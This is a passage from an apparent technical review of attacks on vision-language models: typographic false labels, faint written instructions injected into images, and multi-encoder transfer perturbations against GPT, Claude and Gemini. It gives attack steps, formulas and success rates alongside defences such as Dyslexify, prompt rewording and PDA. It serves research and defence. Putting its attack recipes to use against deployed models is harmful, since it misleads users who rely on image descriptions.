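The median error rose from 282 kilometres on the original images to 1,347 kilometres on those with a conflicting place, and the average score fell by 17.2 points. Losing the true words accounts for 9.4 points of that fall, and the false words account for the other 7.8. The images with the words removed are therefore a fairer baseline for the attack than the originals.

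By this score, unrelated words did almost as much damage as a conflicting place name. But the unrelated words were not a neutral control, because Li and colleagues had asked for them in a different language or script. Thai writing on a German street, for example, is evidence for Thailand even if it names no town. The two kinds of text differed more in the size of the errors. Unrelated text added an average of 959 kilometres to the error compared with images without the words, and conflicting place names added 1,577.

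A smaller set of 1,732 photographs had false place names that the researchers could locate on a map. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of predictions were within 50 kilometres of the false place. On average, predictions from all 20 models moved towards the false place, but a few large shifts accounted for much of that movement. For some models, fewer than half the predictions moved closer.

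GPT-4o kept nearly all its accuracy when a note with a misleading word stood beside a household object, but lost about a quarter of its score when street scenes contained false words. The tests use different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits the view that models add up evidence. A clear photograph of a clock is strong evidence against "taxi", while a row of houses is often weak evidence against a place name. A person who relied on a sign with the wrong place name would often make the same mistake.

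### What the prompt contributes

The standard prompt in *SIGNPOST-BENCH* asks only for coordinates, so the text gives the model no evidence about the place. The *SCAM* prompt limits the candidate answers to the object and the written word. This restricts the attacker less than it seems to, because the attacker's word is on the list. Someone who wrote the list without knowing about the attack would usually leave that word out, so Westerhoff and colleagues tested the hardest case for such a list. They didn't also ask the same models an open question, so their results can't show how much the list helped or hurt.

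Another possible defence is to warn the model. Cheng, Xiao and Xu (2024) argued that more informative prompts could reduce the damage from typographic attacks. Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, but the models remained about as vulnerable as before.

Li and colleagues also tested prompts on two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. One prompt asked the model to report the visual evidence, the written evidence and whether the two agreed before giving a location. Another was a defence prompt about conflicts between the writing and the scene. The table gives scores on images where the writing suggests a place that conflicts with the scene, and the share of those images for which the model reported a conflict.

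| Model | Prompt | Location score | Conflicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Coordinates only | 36.9% | not asked |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Report the evidence | 38.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Defence prompt | 37.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coordinates only | 20.4% | not asked |
| GPT-4o-mini | Report the evidence | 15.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Defence prompt | 18.7% | 19.3% |

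Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 43.2% and GPT-4o-mini 28.4% when the words were removed from the pictures. If the defence prompt had made the models ignore the words, their scores should have risen to about those levels. With the defence prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash reported far more conflicts than when it only described the evidence, but its location score was slightly lower. Noticing a conflict was therefore not enough to resolve it, as Hua and colleagues had also found in models given false captions.

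Two further tests used simpler questions. When asked whether the writing was consistent with the scene, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini 13.9%. (This measure, conflict recall, comes from a different prompt from the one in the table.) The other prompt asked for the country and told the models to infer one from the scenery alone, compare it with the writing, and explain which was more reliable if the two disagreed. Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the false words in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.8%. Two models are too few to show whether newer ones respond better to warnings.

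None of these prompts contains independent evidence for the right answer. Telling the model in clean text that the photograph shows a street in Michigan would be a different test, closer to the experiments on conflicts between an image and separate text.

### Instructions written in the image

An attacker can also write instructions in an image, rather than the name of a false object. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, added written instructions to a picture of a tiger and tested models of different sizes on it. Every model could report the words, but only the larger ones, including LLaVA-NeXT with 72 billion parameters and GPT-4, followed the instructions. LLaVA models with 8, 13 and 32 billion parameters did not.

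In the sticky-note results, by contrast, larger language models usually made fewer mistakes. The two attacks work differently. When an image contains a false label, the model has to weigh the label against the object, and a stronger model may be better at this. A written instruction works only if the model can carry it out, which larger models also do better. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kimura and colleagues, also with written instructions, in which the models that read better were more vulnerable. Zhu's comparison uses a single picture, and the models differ in training as well as size, so it only suggests a pattern.

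### Making CLIP ignore writing

Some defences change the model itself, but Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, leaves the image encoder unchanged and modifies the labels. It learns one artificial word, a vector that matches no real word, and places it before each class name. Training adjusts this vector so that pictures with misleading writing still match the label of the object they show. A suitable change to the text stream can therefore give CLIP some protection, but it requires training on labelled examples of the attack, and a user could not type the learned vector into a prompt.

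In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that process written words. The encoder keeps a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector, which CLIP compares with the labels. They trained probes, as Hua and colleagues had, to recover the object and the written word from the summary vector at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes recovered the word with over 99% accuracy.

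To find the attention heads that carry writing from the patches to the summary vector, Hufe and colleagues added words at a known place in 10,000 photographs and scored each head $h$ by

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{p\in W}A_{h,p}(x)}{\sum_{p}A_{h,p}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,p}(x)$ is the attention the head gives to patch $p$ in picture $x$, and $W$ is the set of patches with writing. If a head gives the patches a total attention of 0.8, of which 0.6 falls on the writing, that picture adds 0.75 to its score.

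The defence, also called Dyslexify, then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank all the heads by their score.
2. Take the highest-ranked remaining head and measure accuracy with its contribution to the summary vector set to zero.
3. Skip the head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
4. Otherwise disable it permanently, unless accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by a full percentage point, in which case stop.
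5. Continue down the ranking, and stop after ten skipped heads in a row.

At most about a tenth of the heads end up disabled. The procedure changes no weights and needs no gradients. Hufe and colleagues compared it with Defense-Prefix on one size of CLIP, ViT-L:

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, misleading words | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling, misleading words | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
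| PAINT, misleading words | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary pictures | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, ordinary pictures | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, ordinary pictures | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Both defences helped on every set with misleading words, but which one did better depended on the set. Two of the sets are small, with 180 pictures in Disentangling and 110 in PAINT. Hufe and colleagues also applied their method to a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading words lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and disabling heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%.

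Liu and colleagues select the heads without labelled pictures. Averaged over five sizes of CLIP, one version of their method raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.4 points. Dyslexify reached 66.1% on RTA-100. They also tried suppressing a head only when its output for the current picture was unusually large. With their other way of selecting heads, this reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points but weakened the protection somewhat.

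### The cost of not reading

The small losses on ordinary pictures measure only object recognition, and a model can name a dish or an aircraft without being able to read a menu or a tail number. Performance should drop much more on tasks that depend on reading, because the disabled heads are the ones that carry written words to the summary vector. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their models for uses in which the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of text recognition.

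*SIGNPOST-BENCH* gives a rough idea of that value for one task. Suppose a model ignored all the writing it would otherwise use and scored 37.7%, the average with the words removed, on both genuine and altered photographs. Compared with a model that reads, it would lose 9.4 points on genuine photographs and gain 7.8 on those with a false place name. Ignoring writing would improve overall accuracy only if the attacker had altered more than $9.4/(9.4+7.8)$, or about 55%, of the photographs. That threshold could be different where a single wrong answer would do serious harm.

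Disabling these heads may also do little to protect generative models. Dyslexify keeps the written word out of the summary vector, but LLaVA's language model takes the patch vectors as input, and those still contain the word. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They also write that an adaptive attack is not feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. This seems too strong, since an attacker could try different words, fonts and positions against the defended model and keep whichever worked best, without computing a gradient. BERT-Attack already searches for harmful words in captions in a similar way. The reported gains therefore apply to attackers who have not adjusted to the defence.

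### Faint words and imperceptible perturbations

A sticky note beside a clock leaves the clock's pixels unchanged, so a good language model can still answer "clock". A perturbation optimised against the vision encoder changes the vectors that represent the clock itself. GPT-4o's 96.8% accuracy on handwritten notes is therefore no reason to expect similar accuracy under such an attack. For the same reason, a defence that disables the attention heads that read text has no obvious effect on a perturbation that imitates the features of another object.

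Zhu's main experiment falls between the two cases. It kept the written instructions within the pixel budgets usual for imperceptible attacks, so the words were faint enough for a person to overlook. LLaVA-NeXT-72B had to identify the breed in each of 500 pictures of cats and dogs, choosing from four options in the prompt, one of them correct. Its error rate was 9.0% on the original pictures and 41.2% on pictures with faint instructions at a budget of 8/255. At the same budget, perturbations computed with gradients on a smaller model or on the shared vision encoder raised the error rate to at most 23.6%. Zhu did not run a gradient attack on the full 72B model because of the computation required, so the comparison is with transferred attacks, not the strongest white-box ones.

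A small pixel budget therefore doesn't rule out readable words, and the clean list of breeds didn't prevent the errors even though it included the right answer. The failed warnings are also relevant to ordinary perturbations, but only by analogy. A warning about writing describes something the model can find in the picture. If that rarely helps, a general warning that someone may have altered the pixels will probably help even less, because it gives the model nothing specific to disregard.

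## Transferred attacks on commercial models

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep their models' weights private, so anyone who wants to fool these models with imperceptible changes, rather than written words, has to rely on transfer attacks. Attackers usually compute the perturbation on public vision encoders. A targeted attack of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose a picture and a false caption, such as a photograph of a street and "two giraffes beside a building".
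2. Change the pixels, within the budget, until one or more public encoders place the picture close to the false caption, or close to another picture that fits it.
3. Upload the altered picture to the commercial model with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a one-sentence description.
4. Ask a language model to score how similar the reply is to the false caption, from 0 to 1, and count the attack as a success above some threshold.

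The false caption guides the attacker's computation but never reaches the commercial model, so the text stream stays clean.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced the basic method, AttackVLM, in 2023. It turns the false caption into a picture with an image generator, then matches the attacked image to that picture in CLIP's vector space. That year, Dong, Chen and colleagues reported that transferred images made Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, give wrong descriptions in 22% of cases. Chain of Attack, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, repeatedly captions the partly altered image and uses the captions to choose the next change.

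### Combining several encoders

A perturbation computed on one encoder may exploit a peculiarity that no other encoder shares. To avoid this, most recent attacks maximise the average similarity over several encoders:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(t^*)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $t^*$ is the false caption, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the image and text encoders of the $i$-th public model. Suppose one change to the pixels raises the similarity by 6 units on the first of three encoders and lowers it by 1 on the other two, while a second change raises it by 2 on all three. An attacker targeting only the first encoder would choose the first change. An attacker targeting all three would choose the second, because it raises the average similarity by 2 rather than 1.3. The second change is more likely to work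 on a fourth encoder that the attacker has never seen.

Huang, Luo and colleagues tested AttackVLM with one encoder at a time in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (AAAI 2026). The attack succeeded, meaning that GPT-4o's description came close enough to the false caption, for 0% to 6% of images. Four newer attacks that used several encoders succeeded for 42% to 96%. Huang and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the mixture of encoders, but the newer attacks also differ from AttackVLM in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mixture's effect.

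Their own attack, TGGR, uses both the false caption and a generated picture of it. The picture gives more detailed guidance, but it also contains things that the caption never mentioned, such as the breed of a dog. Let $d_T$ be the change to the pixels that moves the attacked image towards the caption, and $d_I$ the change that moves it towards the generated picture. At the first step, the two directions opposed each other for 15.5% of the images, and near the end they did so for 83.5%. When they conflict, TGGR removes the part of $d_I$ that works against the caption:

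$$d_I'=d_I-\frac{d_I\cdot d_T}{\lVert d_T\rVert^2}\,d_T\quad\text{if}\quad d_I\cdot d_T<0$$

It then moves the image in the direction $0.7\,d_I'+0.3\,d_T$. For example, if $d_T$ is (1, 0) and $d_I$ is (−3, 4), mixing them directly in these proportions gives (−1.8, 2.8), which moves the image away from the caption. Removing the part of $d_I$ that conflicts with $d_T$ leaves $d_I'$ = (0, 4), and the mixture becomes (0.3, 2.8).

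On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded for 82% of images with the generated picture alone, 74% with the caption alone, 92% with a simple mixture and 96% with the correction. Huang and colleagues describe a sample of 200 images, but all their success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that they judged success on only 50. The correction's 4-point gain over the simple mixture would then be a difference of two images.

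### Choosing where to change the picture

In *When and Where to Attack?*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by choosing which parts of the image to change first. Their attack, SAGA, records the open model Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to each region of the original picture as the model describes it. The attack then runs for 300 steps in ten stages, starting with heavily attended regions that each cover a tenth of the picture and expanding to the whole picture by the last stage. Each step alters a random crop from the current region to bring it closer to the false caption on three CLIP encoders.

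The perturbation budget was 16/255, and an attack succeeded if the similarity score exceeded 0.5. M-Attack, one of the comparison methods, takes random crops from the whole picture, while AnyAttack trains a network to generate the perturbation.

| Model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6% | 35% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4% | 36% | 52% |
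| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 2% | 22% | 35% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7% | 44% | 59% |

Targeting high-attention regions accounts for only part of SAGA's advantage over M-Attack. When Kwak and colleagues targeted the least attended regions instead, the attack still succeeded for 46.2% of images on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is 5.6 percentage points below the normal version but about 10 points above M-Attack.

For both OpenAI and Google, the newer model was harder to attack than the older one, but the models also differ in size and purpose. Private weights don't seem to be what makes a model hard to attack. SAGA also attacked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, without using its weights, and succeeded on only 25% of images, a lower rate than on any of the commercial models.

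### What counts as a success

As with other attacks on captioning, these percentages depend heavily on the threshold. An expanded version of the SAGA paper gives the attack's success rates at four thresholds:

| Similarity required | GPT-5 mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 72% | 76% |
| Above 0.5 | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| Above 0.7 | 29% | 37% | 45% |
| Above 0.8 | 15% | 19% | 27% |

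The judge's instructions reserve scores of 0.8 or more for closely related descriptions of the same subject. Scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean the two texts share a general theme but describe different things. Huang and colleagues used 0.3 as their threshold, so the 96% on GPT-4o doesn't mean the model nearly always repeated the attacker's claim.

A failed targeted attack can still do harm, because the reply may be wrong without resembling the false caption. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the false caption was about a luggage cart, but after M-Attack the model described a sailboat's mast and rigging with a distorted cityscape faintly laid over them. A judge looking for a luggage cart would score the attack as a failure, yet anyone who relied on the description would think the image included a city. The wording also suggests that the model picked up traces of the perturbation without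 identifying them as an attack.

The judge may also make errors. In Huang and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o scored its own descriptions. Kwak and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge and also counted how many keywords from the false caption appeared in the reply. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, SAGA's keyword score ranged from 0.83 under the loosest matching rule to 0.22 under the strictest, so this score depends on the matching rule as much as the judge's results depend on the threshold.

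Some of the rival attacks' results are also inconsistent. On GPT-5 mini, M-Attack's success rate is 35% at a threshold of 0.5 but 24% at 0.3. Lowering the threshold can't turn successes into failures, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different run. SAGA's figures don't have this problem, but the inconsistency makes its lead over M-Attack on GPT-5 mini uncertain.

### Captions and questions under the same attack

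The SAGA and TGGR studies covered only captioning. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) used the same attacked images for captioning and question answering. Its attack, MABA, is untargeted and uses a single public encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, with a budget of 16/255.

With $y$ for the picture's true caption, the attack can be written as

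$$\min_{\delta}\;\cos\big(A^{\top}f(x+\delta),\,A^{\top}g(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{6}\sum_{l=12}^{17}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(\sigma_i^{(l)}\big)^{2.5}$$

The first term moves the picture away from its true caption. Li and colleagues trained the projection matrix $A$ on pictures and captions to stand in for the unseen part of the commercial model that connects its encoder to its language model. The second term weakens the features that distinguish one part of the picture from another. The attack subtracts the average patch vector from each image patch's vector at layer $l$, then splits the result into separate patterns whose strengths are the singular values $\sigma_i^{(l)}$. Reducing the ten largest values removes much of the detail that identifies objects. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.36.

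Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO photographs. They asked each model to describe every picture in one short sentence and to answer 5,162 VQAv2 questions with a word or short phrase each. GPT-4o scored the captions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with human ones, and the researchers scored the answers with the standard VQAv2 accuracy metric.

| Model | Caption score, clean → attacked | Loss | Question accuracy, clean → attacked | Loss |
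|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5 → 42.1 | 50% | 80.9% → 62.2% | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 → 44.0 | 46% | 72.4% → 61.4% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 → 39.1 | 54% | 79.7% → 57.9% | 27% |

Relative to their clean scores, all three models lost about half of their caption score but no more than 27% of their question accuracy. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in older open models. Both tests used the same models and attacked images, so differences in models or images can't explain the gap.

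Different text-only baselines might explain the gap between the two tasks. Suppose the models would score zero on captioning without the image. The same share of the image's contribution would then survive the attack on both tasks if the models' scores on the questions without the image were about 44% for GPT-5, 48% for Claude and 39% for Gemini. Such baselines are plausible, since Cui and colleagues' strongest attack left three open models between 40% and 45% on VQAv2, but Li and colleagues did not test the models without images.

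Their results by type of answer are also evidence of guessing. Averaged over seven open models, the attack removed 58% of the caption score, compared with 17% of the accuracy on yes-or-no questions, 40% on questions about numbers and 44% on the rest. The loss was therefore much closer to the loss for captions when answers were hard to guess. Li and colleagues instead suggest that yes-or-no accuracy fell less because an attack can rarely reverse the meaning of a prominent object completely.

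Some of the remaining gap may be because many questions are about something the attack didn't target, as Cui and colleagues suggested for their own attacks. MABA moves each picture away from its caption, so the comparison would be fairer with an attack optimised against a range of questions, like QAVA.

The wording of the questions could have helped somewhat, but these results are not evidence that GPT-5, Claude or Gemini use clean text to correct for an attacked image. Showing that would require a test in which the text contains evidence for the answer, such as a true passage about the attacked picture. None of these three studies ran such a test on a commercial model.

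A more capable language model doesn't seem to reduce the attack's effect either. Li and colleagues compared open models that share a vision encoder but have language models of different sizes. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL's caption score was about the same with 3 billion parameters as with 72 billion. In the InternVL3 family, the versions with a much larger vision encoder did better. Those versions also have larger language models, but language model size made little difference among models that shared an encoder.

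### Limits of tests on closed models

A commercial service may resize or compress an uploaded picture before the model receives it, and either step could disrupt an adversarial perturbation. Kwak and colleagues tested JPEG compression and blurring on four models, three of them commercial. SAGA's average success rate fell from 49% to 45% after compression and to 41% after blurring. An attacker can counter such processing by optimising the image over many randomly transformed copies. This raised the success rate to 53% after compression and 51% after blurring, so ordinary processing is a weak defence. DPS, a defence designed for vision-language models, reduced success to 24%, or to 37% against this stronger attack.

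Results from different studies are hard to compare. At a threshold of 0.3, Huang and colleagues measured success rates of 80% for M-Attack and 42% for AnyAttack on Gemini-2.0. Kwak and colleagues measured 54% and 10% for the same attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash, at the same threshold and budget. Google may have made the newer model harder to fool, but the two studies also used different judges and image samples. Companies can change a model or its processing without announcing it, and they have released newer models since these tests, so the percentages describe only the versions tested at the time.

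Li and colleagues found that their attack was weaker on commercial models than on most of the open ones, and suggest that the commercial models connect image and text in more complex ways. It may simply be that the commercial models' private encoders differ more from CLIP. In their tests, the attack did the most damage to MiniGPT-4, whose encoder differs mainly in depth from the CLIP version they used. If an attack transfers better to encoders similar to the public one, a high score under attack partly measures how much the private encoder differs from it.

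A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. AttackVLM had a success rate of at most 6% on GPT-4o, so the model would have looked almost immune if Huang and colleagues had tested only that attack. TGGR reached 96% with the same budget. Neither attack used GPT-4o's weights, and attacks on open models are much more effective with access to the weights. MABA lowered LLaVA-OneVision's CIDEr score from 132.2 to 44.9 with a budget of 16/255, while the white-box attack by Malik and colleagues removed a larger share of the older LLaVA-1.5's score with a quarter of that budget.

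## Rewording and splitting the question as a defence

A defender can't easily undo an attacker's changes to an image, but can still change the text that goes with it. Li (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, noted that researchers had rarely studied the text prompt as a defence, and proposed tuning it for models like CLIP. Rewording a question, or splitting it into simpler ones, needs no training or access to the model's weights. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, describes training-free defences as altering the attacked input or its features, whereas rewording alters the text, which the attacker hasn't changed.

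Rewording a question adds no evidence about the picture, so the text evidence $e_T$ in the additive formula of Barua and colleagues stays at zero. Rewording can therefore help only by changing what the model extracts from the image, which requires that the attack left some correct information there.

### Warnings and random strings

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested this on two versions of LLaVA. They attacked 1,000 COCO images with 100 steps of APGD (Auto-PGD) and a budget of 8/255. They then placed different sentences before the captioning instruction. Some warned the model that the image was, or could be, adversarially perturbed. As controls, they used a sentence about clouds over a forgotten city and a string of random letters and digits. These are the CIDEr scores:

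| Text before the instruction | 7B, clean | 7B, attacked | 13B, clean | 13B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.0 | 12.5 | 123.7 | 7.0 |
| Image could be perturbed | 112.8 | 91.5 | 125.3 | 113.5 |
| Image is perturbed | 64.1 | 54.1 | 122.1 | 114.7 |
| Random sentence | 108.0 | 88.5 | 120.7 | 111.1 |
| Random string | 120.9 | 94.6 | 120.5 | 111.7 |

On the smaller model, the meaningless string worked better than either warning. On the larger one, the warnings beat the controls by at most 3.5 points. The meaning of the warning therefore contributed little. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their inputs when the relationship between those inputs is unclear. A simpler explanation is that the attack worked only with the exact prompt it was optimised for, so almost any change disrupted it. In earlier experiments on LLaVA, attacks optimised for one prompt also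 transferred poorly to others.

A model can't reach a CIDEr score of 94.6 by guessing, so these attacked images must have kept most of their visual information. But an attacker who expected the random string could include it in the optimisation, and the preprint reports no such test.

For question answering, a second language model based on Mistral 7B rewrote each VQAv2 question. Simple rephrasing raised the smaller LLaVA's accuracy on attacked images from 26.7% to 48.8%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images only from 70.0% to 68.3%. When the second model was asked to make the questions longer, LLaVA's accuracy was lower than with simple rephrasing, at 42.2% on attacked images and 57.1% on clean ones.

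Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report two "warning" conditions for questions, but here they warned the rewriting model, Mistral, that the image was or could be perturbed, and asked it for a longer question with the same meaning. LLaVA then received the rewritten question. The resulting accuracies of 50.7% and 50.0% are therefore not evidence that LLaVA benefits from a warning about an attack.

The gain on questions is also harder to interpret than the gain on captions. Earlier results make it plausible that LLaVA can guess 40% to 45% of the answers without the image. If so, the attack pushed its accuracy well below this text-only baseline, and rephrasing mostly brought it back to the baseline rather than restoring its use of the image.

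### Image resolution, model size and a second encoder

The same study compared several designs, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Higher image resolution gave no consistent protection. Under attack at 8/255, raising the CLIP encoder's resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the caption score from 6.3 to 12.5 but lowered VQAv2 accuracy from 27.6% to 26.7%. With SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, going from 224 to 384 pixels lowered the caption score from 7.3 to 6.9 and raised VQAv2 accuracy from 30.4% to 31.2%.

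A larger language model didn't consistently help either. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had a lower caption score under attack than the 7-billion version (7.0 against 12.5) but higher accuracy on questions (33.6% against 26.7%). The figures for other budgets are unreliable because several rows for the two sizes contain identical numbers.

Another of these experiments is more relevant to clean text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built models with two vision encoders and attacked only the image sent to one of them, DINOv2. The other encoder, CLIP, received the original image. The caption score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0, and from 125.9 to 25.2 when SigLIP replaced CLIP. The models wrote wrong captions although they also received the unaltered image, so a second, clean input doesn't guarantee a correct output even when it contains all the evidence needed.

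### How PDA works

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, turned rewording into a longer procedure called Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation. A helper language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, handles the text and never receives the image. For a question about a picture, the procedure is as follows:

1. The helper writes five paraphrases of the question.
2. For each paraphrase, the helper writes three simpler "atomic" questions, each about one visible fact.
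3. The vision-language model answers all 15 atomic questions about the image.
4. The helper combines the three answers for each paraphrase into one answer to the original question.
5. The answer that most of the five paraphrases support becomes the output.

This is a form of query decomposition that doesn't need a list of candidate objects, unlike the method of Cui and colleagues, who asked whether each candidate was present. The helper is instructed to avoid specific nouns from the original question, for example by writing "long-necked animal" instead of "giraffe", and to write overlapping questions, so that the answer to one can reveal a false answer to another.

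Take the question "Is this rice noodle soup?", which Xu and colleagues use as the example in those instructions. Suppose an attacked photograph makes the model answer "no". The helper might paraphrase the question as "Is this a soup with rice noodles?" and split it into three:

- Are thin noodle strands visible?
- What texture do the noodles have: translucent, opaque or other?
- Is liquid broth present?

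If the model answers "yes", "translucent" and "yes", the helper concludes that the dish is probably rice noodle soup, and this paraphrase counts as a vote for "yes". If two other paraphrases also lead to "yes" and the remaining two lead to "no", the final answer is "yes", by three votes to two.

The idea of voting comes from randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. That defence has a mathematical guarantee for small enough image changes. The guarantee doesn't carry over to PDA, because PDA varies the question and leaves the attacked image unchanged.

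### Large gains on questions, small gains on captions

Xu and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 using PGD with a perturbation budget of 2/255. ImageNet-D is a set of synthetic images of objects, and CLIPScore measures how similar a caption is to the human descriptions. FARE is an adversarially trained vision encoder. SemanticSmooth, a defence originally designed for language models, takes a vote over ten paraphrases of the question without splitting it. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then on attacked images.

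| Defence | VQAv2 accuracy | ImageNet-D accuracy | COCO CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% → 44.5% | 62.5% → 24.8% | 0.858 → 0.753 |
| SemanticSmooth, paraphrases | 85.0% → 45.2% | 63.8% → 27.6% | 0.850 → 0.748 |
| FARE | 82.8% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 51.1% | 0.835 → 0.806 |
| PDA | 87.1% → 75.4% | 75.8% → 57.0% | 0.860 → 0.774 |

On VQAv2, PDA recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack and scored higher than FARE, the robust encoder, without FARE's loss of accuracy on clean images. On captioning, it recovered only a fifth of the loss and scored lower than FARE. PDA starts from the model's short caption and edits it only where the answers to follow-up questions clearly contradict it, so a wrong caption remains unless the model correctly answers questions about the same attacked image.

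The ImageNet-D result is less impressive than it looks. In the published examples, the model chooses between two options, such as "jeans" and "t shirt". If all the questions had that form, random guessing would score 50%, and PDA's margin above chance under attack would be about 27% of its margin on clean images. PDA also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures by 13 points, so part of its advantage does not come from resisting attacks.

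Paraphrasing alone barely helped, with SemanticSmooth raising VQAv2 accuracy by less than one point. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, however, gained 22 points from a single rephrasing, probably because the attacks differed. Their attack drove LLaVA's accuracy on the original question far below any plausible text-only baseline, but the damage was largely specific to that wording. The attack on PDA lowered accuracy on the original question less, but almost all of the damage carried over to paraphrases.

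### A weak attack

The PGD attack seems to have been weak. Without a defence, LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy fell only from 45% to 39% when the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255. With PDA, accuracy fell from 75% to 72%. Xu and colleagues take this smaller drop as a sign that PDA also withstands stronger attacks, but a larger budget makes an attack much stronger only if the attacker uses it well.

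Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, ran a more thorough attack on the same size of LLaVA-1.5. They ran APGD for 100 steps against each of the five most common human answers in turn, and stopped attacking a question once its score reached zero. They then attacked the surviving questions again at higher numerical precision, and finally tried to force the replies "Maybe" and "Word". The two attacks compare as follows on VQAv2 at 2/255:

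| Vision encoder | PGD in the PDA tests | Attack in *Robust CLIP* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 86.2% → 44.5% | 74.5% → 2.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% → 70.3% | 71.7% → 34.9% or 68.3% → 40.7% |

The two FARE results in the last column are for encoders trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The clean scores differ, probably because the two teams used different questions or scoring rules, but that can't explain the difference between 44.5% and 2.9%. At 4/255, the stronger attack reduced the undefended model to zero. PDA therefore leads FARE only under the weaker attack, which left FARE with nearly twice the accuracy it had under the stronger one.

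A better attack can also make a defence look much weaker. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their attack with an older one on OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder. At 2/255, the caption score was 67.9 under the older attack and 30.4 under theirs, which also ran about eight times faster. There is no comparable result for PDA, so its accuracy under a strong attack is unknown.

Compressing the attacked image as a JPEG, which takes no account of the question, raised VQAv2 accuracy from 45% to 68%, a gain of 23 points compared with PDA's 30. Random changes to the image, of the kind used to vary training data, raised it to 70%. A perturbation that ordinary compression can disrupt is a poor test of whether text protects a model. Combining PDA with either image defence worked better than using one defence alone, reaching 77% with compression and 80% with random changes, so the text-side method does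 add something. But Kwak and colleagues showed that attackers can also prepare for compression.

### What the helper contributes

PDA places a capable language model, GPT-4.1-mini, between the user and the vision-language model. GPT-4.1-mini can often infer a likely answer from the question and general knowledge, even when the vision-language model's answers about the picture are wrong. The instructions for the final stage encourage such inference, such as concluding "forest" from "trees" and "leaves".

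Xu and colleagues chose VQAv2 partly because its design reduces how often a model can guess the answer from the question. They don't report PDA's score without the image, which would be the text-only baseline. If that baseline were 45%, PDA would have kept $(75.4-45)/(87.1-45)$, or 72%, of the image's contribution under attack. If it were 60%, the share would be 57%. Guessing could explain the whole result only if the baseline were around 75%, which is hard to believe for this data set. Some visual information evidently reached the helper, but the published results don't show how much.

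Three versions of PDA that need less computation and don't split the question give a further clue, because they involve the helper to different degrees. In PDA-PV, the helper only writes the alternative questions, and a vote among the model's answers decides the result. In PDA-RDA, the model also gives a short reason for each answer, and the helper reviews all five answers and reasons together. In PDA-RJV, the helper judges each answer and its reason separately before the vote.

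| Version | VQAv2, attacked | ImageNet-D, attacked | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.2% | 26.8% | 4.5 |
| PDA-PV | 58.4% | 57.0% | 5.5 |
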